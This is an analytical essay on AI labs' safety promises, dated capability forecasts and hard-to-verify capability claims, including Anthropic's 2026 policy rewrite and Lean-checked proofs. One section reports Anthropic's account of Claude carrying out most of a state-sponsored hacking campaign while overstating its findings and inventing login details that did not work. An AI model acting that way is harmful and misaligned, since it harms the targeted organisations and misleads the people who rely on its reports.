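Suppose three labs are each deciding whether to go ahead with a risky model. Going ahead earns a lab 10 in profit and influence but causes expected harm of 4 to every lab, including itself. If all three go ahead, each ends up with 10 − 12 = −2. If all three pause, each gets 0, which is better for everyone. But a lab that pauses alone gets −8, because it still suffers the harm from the other two. Whatever the others do, a lab improves its own result by 6 if it goes ahead.

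A lab can therefore promise sincerely to pause and later find that it does better by going ahead. The same problem, called time inconsistency, made central banks' promises of low inflation hard to believe. The promise brings recruits and goodwill early, but the lab has to give something up only when a dangerous model is ready. OpenAI's announcement of the 20% pledge, for instance, was also a job advertisement. In the example, the lab keeps its promise only if it would lose more than 6 in trust by breaking it.

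In this example, a promise to pause if the others do would solve the problem. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doubts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such a promise would work in practice. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A lab that sees no danger expects a payoff of 10 if everyone goes ahead and 0 if everyone pauses, so it would reject even a general pause.

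### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). In a statement that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons more fully on the day of the change. It had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models showed enough dangerous biological knowledge to pass the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and longer studies did not clearly show that it was high. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards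 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. He argues that the old promise was making Anthropic's risk assessments less reliable. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced a pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

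This is the best argument for the change, because outsiders depend on those assessments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, while admitting that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". If it had concluded otherwise, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals, but would not have had to pause. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. But crossing the next threshold would have placed a much heavier burden on the company.

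Karnofsky also believes that no leading company would pause for long because of a policy like this, so dropping the promise gives regulators a more accurate picture. In Barro and Gordon's model, a modest promise that the speaker will keep is worth more than a strict one it will break, which partly supports his view. The new promises are easier to keep. By April, Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals, but these only required it to launch some research projects and complete an internal report.

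When Anthropic loosened its tests in 2024, a writer on LessWrong objected in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the limits had become vaguer and that the chief executive, who would judge the evidence, had a strong incentive to release models. The writer identified the weakness early, though without quite predicting that Anthropic would drop the promise. After the rewrite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked people to remember that he had been "right to call it empty". A LessWrong commenter asked where he had said so in advance.

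Calling the old policy "empty" goes too far. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit it with better defences against people who seek help from Anthropic's models with biological or chemical weapons. Those defences exist, though both have an interest in crediting the policy for them.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless.

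One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post had heard from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but replied that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses. Both accounts are believable. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, as thezvi points out, and the employees may have believed in a firmer commitment than he had in mind.

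### Breaches, escape clauses and new conditions

Outsiders who learn that a lab has stopped keeping a promise may not know whether the lab broke a rule that was still in force, used an escape clause after its stated condition was met, or changed the rule because of a condition it thought of only after making the promise.

These should affect trust very differently. Suppose outsiders start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a lab meant its promise. The frequencies in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

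| What the lab does | How often a sincere lab would do it | How often an insincere lab would do it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an escape clause whose condition has come true | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Revises the promise under a new condition | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Breaks the promise without saying so | 5% | 50% | 9% |

If outsiders know only that the lab revised its promise, and think the first two situations equally likely, their belief falls to about 36%. Either kind of lab then loses 14 points of trust, instead of 6 for one that used its escape clause honestly and 30 for one that invented its condition afterwards.

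OpenAI appears to have broken its 20% pledge, if Kahn's sources are right. Anthropic also broke its first policy in small ways. It reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

The 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. Anthropic used the amendment procedure it had announced in 2023, and Karnofsky stresses that the policy was always open to revision. But a general right to amend comes with no specific conditions for changing a promise. If it counted as an escape clause, every promise in the policy would have been optional from the start, as one of the LessWrong critics complained.

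The escape clause of May 2025 applied if a rival crossed a danger threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It also complained that tests were unclear and some safeguards unachievable, but it had not listed these problems as conditions earlier.

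Anthropic therefore revised its promise under new conditions. It did so openly and, by its own assessment, before any pause was due, which a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to do. But Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding thresholds within two years, so the timing would also suit an insincere lab that wanted to drop its promise before it became hard to keep.

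### What would help outsiders tell them apart

An observable trigger helps most. Anthropic could not dispute that its tests were three days late, because its first policy had set a three-month interval. Under the 2025 escape clause, by contrast, Anthropic would have judged whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent and whether the risk was serious. The Reserve Bank of Australia kept a similar freedom when it promised to wait until inflation was "sustainably" in its target range. But a precise trigger that looks sensible one year may measure the wrong thing the next.

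Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, but Anthropic didn't publish it until a year later, on the day it took effect. The previous version had required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while the new one allows publication on the same day. A public draft a month earlier would have let critics compare Anthropic's reasons with its old conditions and object while they could still influence the result.

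An outside judge could decide whether a condition had been met. Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only had to be consulted. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers assess the reports but do not decide whether Anthropic may drop a promise. Evaluators with access inside labs and new state reporting laws may partly fill this gap.

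Anthropic did best at publishing its reasons. Anthropic and Karnofsky explained the reasons for the rewrite at length, so outsiders can see that it did not rest on the earlier escape clause. OpenAI published no comparable explanation of what happened to its pledge, so outsiders must either rely on anonymous sources or go without an explanation.

It also helps if an escape clause is unpleasant to use. The 2025 clause would have required Anthropic to tell the public that AI, including its own models, had become dangerous. A lab that only found its promise inconvenient would hesitate to tell its customers that. Karnofsky did not think current models posed a high risk, so he could not honestly have supported such a statement. But if the risk was not high, Anthropic did not yet need the clause and could have kept its old promise for now without pausing anything.

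## Lab forecasts of job losses and of human-level AI

Besides making promises about safety, labs and their leaders issued several forecasts in 2025 with dates attached.

| Forecast | Wording | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed on the usual measure, then probably met late at Anthropic |
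| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due; unemployment is 4.0% |
| Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |

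### Whose code, and which code

Amodei made the first forecast on 10 March 2025, when he said he expected AI to write 90% of the code in "three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. The next day, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told another audience that the figure would be more like 20 to 30% (Fortune, 2025).

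Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the forecast a little over seven months later, charitably reading it as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about half the lines Anthropic's staff merged into shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if one-off scripts were included. Amodei had meanwhile called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said "on many teams" when pressed. Redwood's estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check that figure either.

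The share of code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post by a sceptic who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year expecting to mock it, concluded that AI might by then be writing 90% of all code. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* had earlier judged the forecast nowhere near coming true, citing Microsoft's estimate that AI wrote 20 to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's own projects.

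Amodei's defenders can judge his forecast by all code written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts, while his critics can use all code worldwide. Judged by merged code at Anthropic, which falls between the two, he was wrong about the date but roughly right about the direction and size of the change. Even a correct forecast would have revealed little about jobs. Redwood guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

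### "Could emerge" and "will emerge"

Four days before that talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on AI policy. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does, works alone on tasks that can last weeks, and controls laboratory and factory equipment. It wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

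Anthropic summarised the same document on its website as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If powerful AI arrives in 2035, that summary will be false, though the sentence in the filing will still be defensible. Anthropic also wrote in the filing, without a hedge, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Critics and defenders can therefore quote different sentences to support their case.

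The definition also leaves room for argument about what "most disciplines" requires, even though AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics, one of the disciplines Anthropic listed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics respond to each new achievement by demanding a harder one, which he calls a "neverending shell game". Forecasters can be just as flexible. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". If powerful AI is forecast to be two years away, a two-year delay would double the wait.

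### An intern that OpenAI graded

In October 2025, Sam Altman set a goal for OpenAI to have an AI research intern by September 2026, but admitted that "we may totally fail at this goal". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the intern to handle pieces of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

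OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

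Human interns need supervision too, and in July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI probably met the goal under the September definition, but it is much less clear whether it did under Pachocki's, and only OpenAI has the data. The same dispute is likely in 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would build a true automated researcher "and define what that means". If OpenAI published the definition and the test now, outsiders could at least hold it to them.

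### Scoring a forecast

Saying "right" or "wrong" treats a forecaster who was 55% sure like one who was 99% sure. The Brier score allows for the difference. If p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast's probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Amodei gave no probability for his forecast about code, but Redwood Research suggested that his wording implied about a 65% chance of it coming true within six months. On Redwood's reading, it did not come true in time, so the score is 0.65², or 0.42. A critic who had given it a 20% chance would score 0.04.

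Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had "70 or 80 percent confidence" in his forecast of Nobel-level AI within two, three or "maybe four years". Using the midpoint, 75%, and the longest horizon, his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.06 if it arrives by March 2029 and 0.56 if it does not.

We would learn little about him from either result. Suppose two forecasters both give a 75% chance to everything they predict, but one is careful and is right 75% of the time, while the other exaggerates and is right 50% of the time. Over many forecasts, their average scores would settle near 0.19 and 0.31, respectively. After five forecasts, a judge who trusts anyone with at least four correct would reject the careful forecaster 37% of the time and trust the exaggerator 19% of the time. If the judge instead required at least 26 correct out of 40, each mistake would happen about one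 time in 20.

Forecasts about AI also tend to come true or fail together, because they depend on the same progress, so 40 of them would contain less information than 40 unrelated ones. The actual record is much shorter. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 forecasts and settled five, one of which came true. It collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and few of them came with a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can build a record on human-level AI before it arrives.

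### Forecasters who expected too little

Lab leaders sometimes predicted advances too early, but most other people expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

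Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86, about twice as bad as Amodei's on code. He was also more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

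Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of OpenAI's October results was "complete science fiction".

These errors count as evidence in the labs' favour. Anyone who dismissed lab leaders as salesmen and relied on the median researcher instead would have been off by almost three decades on mathematics. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to assume their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months. If Anthropic's "late 2026" forecast could also take up to three times as long, powerful AI could arrive at any time between then and mid-2030. But nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long.

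### Jobs so far

Amodei's forecast about jobs has fared worse so far, though it has years left to run. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% in the next one to five years. This wording is Axios's paraphrase, and the word "could" makes the forecast hard to refute even in 2030.

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000. These totals cannot show how much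 of the change is due to AI.

In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a more useful comparison (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that customers automate with Claude than among other workers, but hiring of young people into those jobs had softened. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If he is right, the unemployment rate will have less than three years left to climb from around 4% to at least 10%.

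Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. The same forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment by now. People who doubted AI's effect on jobs often doubted its abilities too, but so far only their doubt about jobs has proved correct.

Amodei's own account has changed. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Whether or not employment falls, he can now point to an earlier statement that fits. Boris Cherny took a bigger risk in February when he said that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). That deadline is weeks away, though employers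 could drop the title without cutting engineers' jobs.

### Whether the public believes it

Polls suggest that most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs when Amodei told Axios in May 2025, "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it." In April 2025, 56% told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably mean fewer job opportunities. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 70% in March 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected fewer American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Gallup had found 75% before 2025, so most of this belief is older than the labs' recent warnings. YouGov (2026) found 63% in February 2026, with no significant change since September 2025.

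People who have come to agree with the labs' forecasts may have been persuaded by layoffs in the news or their own use of AI rather than by the labs. The public doesn't seem to trust the industry. Large majorities told CBS News (2026) that AI companies promote AI use in order to gain power and replace workers, and only 27% in Gallup's survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Quinnipiac also found that only 30% of workers worried that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. This is compatible with taking Amodei's forecast literally, because a large majority of workers could expect to keep their jobs even if unemployment reached 20%. Of every 100 people in the labour force, 96 now have work. At 20% unemployment, 80 would, so about one worker in six would have lost a job.

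The polls are therefore evidence against the claim that the public has discounted the forecast that AI will reduce the number of jobs. They don't show whether people have discounted the predicted size or speed of the losses, because the pollsters didn't ask how many jobs would go or by when. Someone who expects AI to eliminate 1% of jobs by 2036 and someone who expects mass unemployment by 2030 would give Gallup the same answer.

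### What a lab gains, and who should discount

Amodei's forecast about code advertised a product that Anthropic sells to programmers. His warning about jobs serves the company's interests less clearly. It promotes AI to employers as a replacement for staff, and he gave it after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's models, but it also invites taxes and public anger. He even suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, which he said was "obviously" not in his economic interest. But no legislature is about to pass such a tax, so he risks little by supporting it. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. Raising even $1 trillion at 3% would take more than $33 trillion in revenue, a forecast that would probably appeal to investors.

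Anthropic sent its forecast to the White House with requests for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, faster government purchases of AI and tighter controls on chip exports to China, all of which would help it commercially. It also asked for more government capacity to test models like its own. The forecast's early date made all these requests more urgent. OpenAI's intern target accompanied a plan to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power, and a company raising that much money benefits from appearing to be on schedule.

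Investors, workers and legislators with the same evidence should discount a forecast by the same amount, since its probability doesn't depend on who hears it. But they should require different probabilities before acting. Suppose they all see a 30% chance of mass unemployment by 2030. If preparing an insurance scheme for displaced workers costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if mass unemployment occurs, legislators should prepare it at any chance above 10%. An investor whose stake will double if the forecast comes true on time, and become worthless otherwise, needs a chance above 50%, so should stay out. A student might sensibly learn to work with AI at 30% but would need much stronger evidence to abandon a degree.

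Timing also matters differently to investors and legislators. A two-year delay could ruin an investor who had borrowed to buy shares, while a legislature might welcome the extra time. Legislators have more reason to be wary of a lab's requests, because they can accept Anthropic's date and still refuse it the 50 gigawatts it asked for.

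## Capability claims that outsiders could and could not check

Nobody can check Amodei's jobs forecast until 2030, but outsiders checked a claim that OpenAI staff made in October 2025 within days. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, which are hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found solutions to the ten problems in papers that were already published.

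Bloom's site lists a problem as "open" if he does not know of a paper that solves it, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). The mathematician Mark Sellke had written, accurately, that the ten problems were "listed as open". In a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Weil changed this to "open for decades". He deleted the post after rivals mocked him. GPT-5 had found forgotten papers, which is a useful skill, and OpenAI would have lost nothing by claiming only that.

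In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disproved a nearly 80-year-old mathematical belief. This time it published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026). His support was more credible than a friendly expert's because he had already contradicted the company in public.

### Proofs that a computer can check

By November 2026 the labs were releasing proofs whose credibility depended much less on anyone's endorsement. The main example is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November.

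The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the grid's rows are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, any method using only addition and multiplication needs at least about

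2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps for an n × n grid, where c is a positive constant. A polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. The permanent therefore takes more steps than any polynomial allows.

Both labs supplied versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at Lean's core tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files and accompanies a 70-page paper. Instead of reading all of it, a sceptic can run the checker, then read the definitions and the final statement to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one in the title. A person still has to do that reading, because Lean would also accept a valid proof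 about a wrongly defined VP.

Anthropic said that no mathematician had checked the proof, and three days later none had checked it completely, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Specialists accepted it anyway. Within about a day, Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field. That evening, Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean certified the proofs well beyond what a journal would demand. He offered to listen to experts who found a real flaw, but expected others to deny the result whatever the evidence. By 29 November, Fortnow's co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, mentioned it as settled in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

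Specialists have never checked everything themselves. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes assuming a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, but also giving up on some celebrated proofs and trusting their authors and others who had read them. With Lean, a mathematician can rely on a program to check a proof instead of a colleague willing to work through it.

The quick acceptance probably had other causes besides Lean. Two rivals had reached the same theorem about four hours apart, and specialists had been studying AI-written proofs for weeks. OpenAI had already used a Lean proof to refute the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Fortnow accepted that refutation in October, though he said in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself. Someone seeing such a proof for the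 first time could reasonably have taken longer to accept it.

### When silence is bad news

Aaronson remarked that Lean proofs had become customary. Economic theory gives one reason a lab might supply a proof without being asked. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can prove how good their product is or keep quiet, but cannot lie.

Suppose many labs have models whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own model's quality and can prove it without effort or expense. If every lab kept quiet, the audience would assume each model was average, at 50, so every lab above 50 would disclose. The remaining silent labs would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and so on down, until the audience took silence to mean a quality of 0 and every lab above 0 disclosed.

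Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia later added a cost of disclosure. Let it be 10 points, so that a lab of quality q ends up with q − 10 if it discloses. If all labs below some cut-off x stay silent, the audience values a silent lab at x/2. A lab exactly at the cut-off gains equally from either choice:

x − 10 = x/2, so x = 20

Labs worth less than 20 stay silent, and the audience values each of them at 10. Disclosing takes 10 off what a lab gets, so a lab worth 30 gets 20 by disclosing, which is better than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A lab worth 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and accepts being undervalued.

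| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What the audience thinks of a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a lab at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Labs below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Labs below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

An audience should hold a lab's silence against it less as the cost of disclosure rises. At a cost of 30, even a lab with a better-than-average model may stay silent.

A lab that says nothing about a capability may have no test result to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free and test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but half the labs have never tested their models and outsiders don't know which. Labs that scored below about 41 can then stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from labs that never tested. Ronald Dye described this effect in 1985. It gives a lab some reason not to run a test, or to hide that it did.

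Some of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October came without Lean proofs. Fortnow explains in *Complexity and Lean* (2026) that statements about a program's running time can be obvious on paper and still very laborious to write in Lean. The lack of a Lean proof was therefore weak evidence against those results, and OpenAI soon added one for a result Fortnow had used as an example.

### Scores with hidden arrangements

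A benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, can be harder for outsiders to check than it seems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. People then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, had agreed not to disclose the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, so some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it.

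When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and got a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the earlier one may have had more computing power for each problem. Later models' scores on the same benchmark showed that the progress was real.

That same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. Its announcement mentioned this, but many readers assumed the ranking applied to the model they could download. LMArena tested the downloadable version within about a week, and it ranked 32nd.

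Both scores were real, but the conditions behind them were a problem. Disclosure theory is of limited help here because an audience can treat silence as bad news only if it knows what is missing, and few readers of a maths score in 2024 would have thought to ask who had paid for the questions.

### A hacking campaign without the usual evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

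When security companies report an intrusion, they usually publish indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that let people search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic published none with its report. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable, according to The Stack. The Stack also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun also had an interest.

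Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). That may have let the recipients verify Anthropic's report, but it gave the public no evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as hiding its detection methods from the attackers. But a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators when it reported on another group it believed was using AI, so the risks of publishing them cannot always be prohibitive.

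The missing indicators mattered less for Anthropic's most striking claim, that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Indicators could help a victim confirm an intrusion, but they could hardly show how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic based the figure on what it could see of how its own model was used. The figure also depends on what counts as work, just as the share of code written by AI depends on whose code counts. Klein said that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, and that people had built it.

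Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, asked for the details needed to test Anthropic's claim: prompts, samples of code, failures and how often people had to step in. Anthropic did disclose some failures, reporting that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work. The report also advertised what Claude could do, but a pure advertisement would probably have left out these failures.

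Readers could reasonably believe that the attack had happened, since Anthropic said it had notified the victims and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. The 80 to 90% figure deserved more skepticism.

### OpenAI opens its training record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki reported how well 13 of the company's models predicted text before any later training. He admitted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the disclosure was justified because he wanted labs to use the measure when agreeing on limits to capability.

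The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that always gives it a 90% chance gets a better, lower score of about 0.11.

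Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that models gave to the right token rose, in relative terms, by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

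METR could redo the arithmetic but not the measurement, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. The text sample is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can change a score per token, since longer tokens are harder to guess. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend.

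The numbers could also be accurate but reflect a temporary burst of progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid improvement came from OpenAI catching up, and it should slow. METR's seven-fold figure cannot rule this out because it covers only ten months of one lab's models.

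Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), broader measures of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer output.

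The disclosure did put pressure on a rival. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and asked Anthropic to explain why if it thought the measure was poor. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), along with objections to using loss as a limit, and wrote that labs rarely share such data. This looks like the first step of the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, except that sellers in their models cannot lie, whereas readers still have to take both labs' curves on trust.

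### What a correct proof leaves open

Kevin Weil was wrong about who had solved the ten Erdős problems. A Lean file would not have caught this error, because it would have confirmed only that the solutions were correct.

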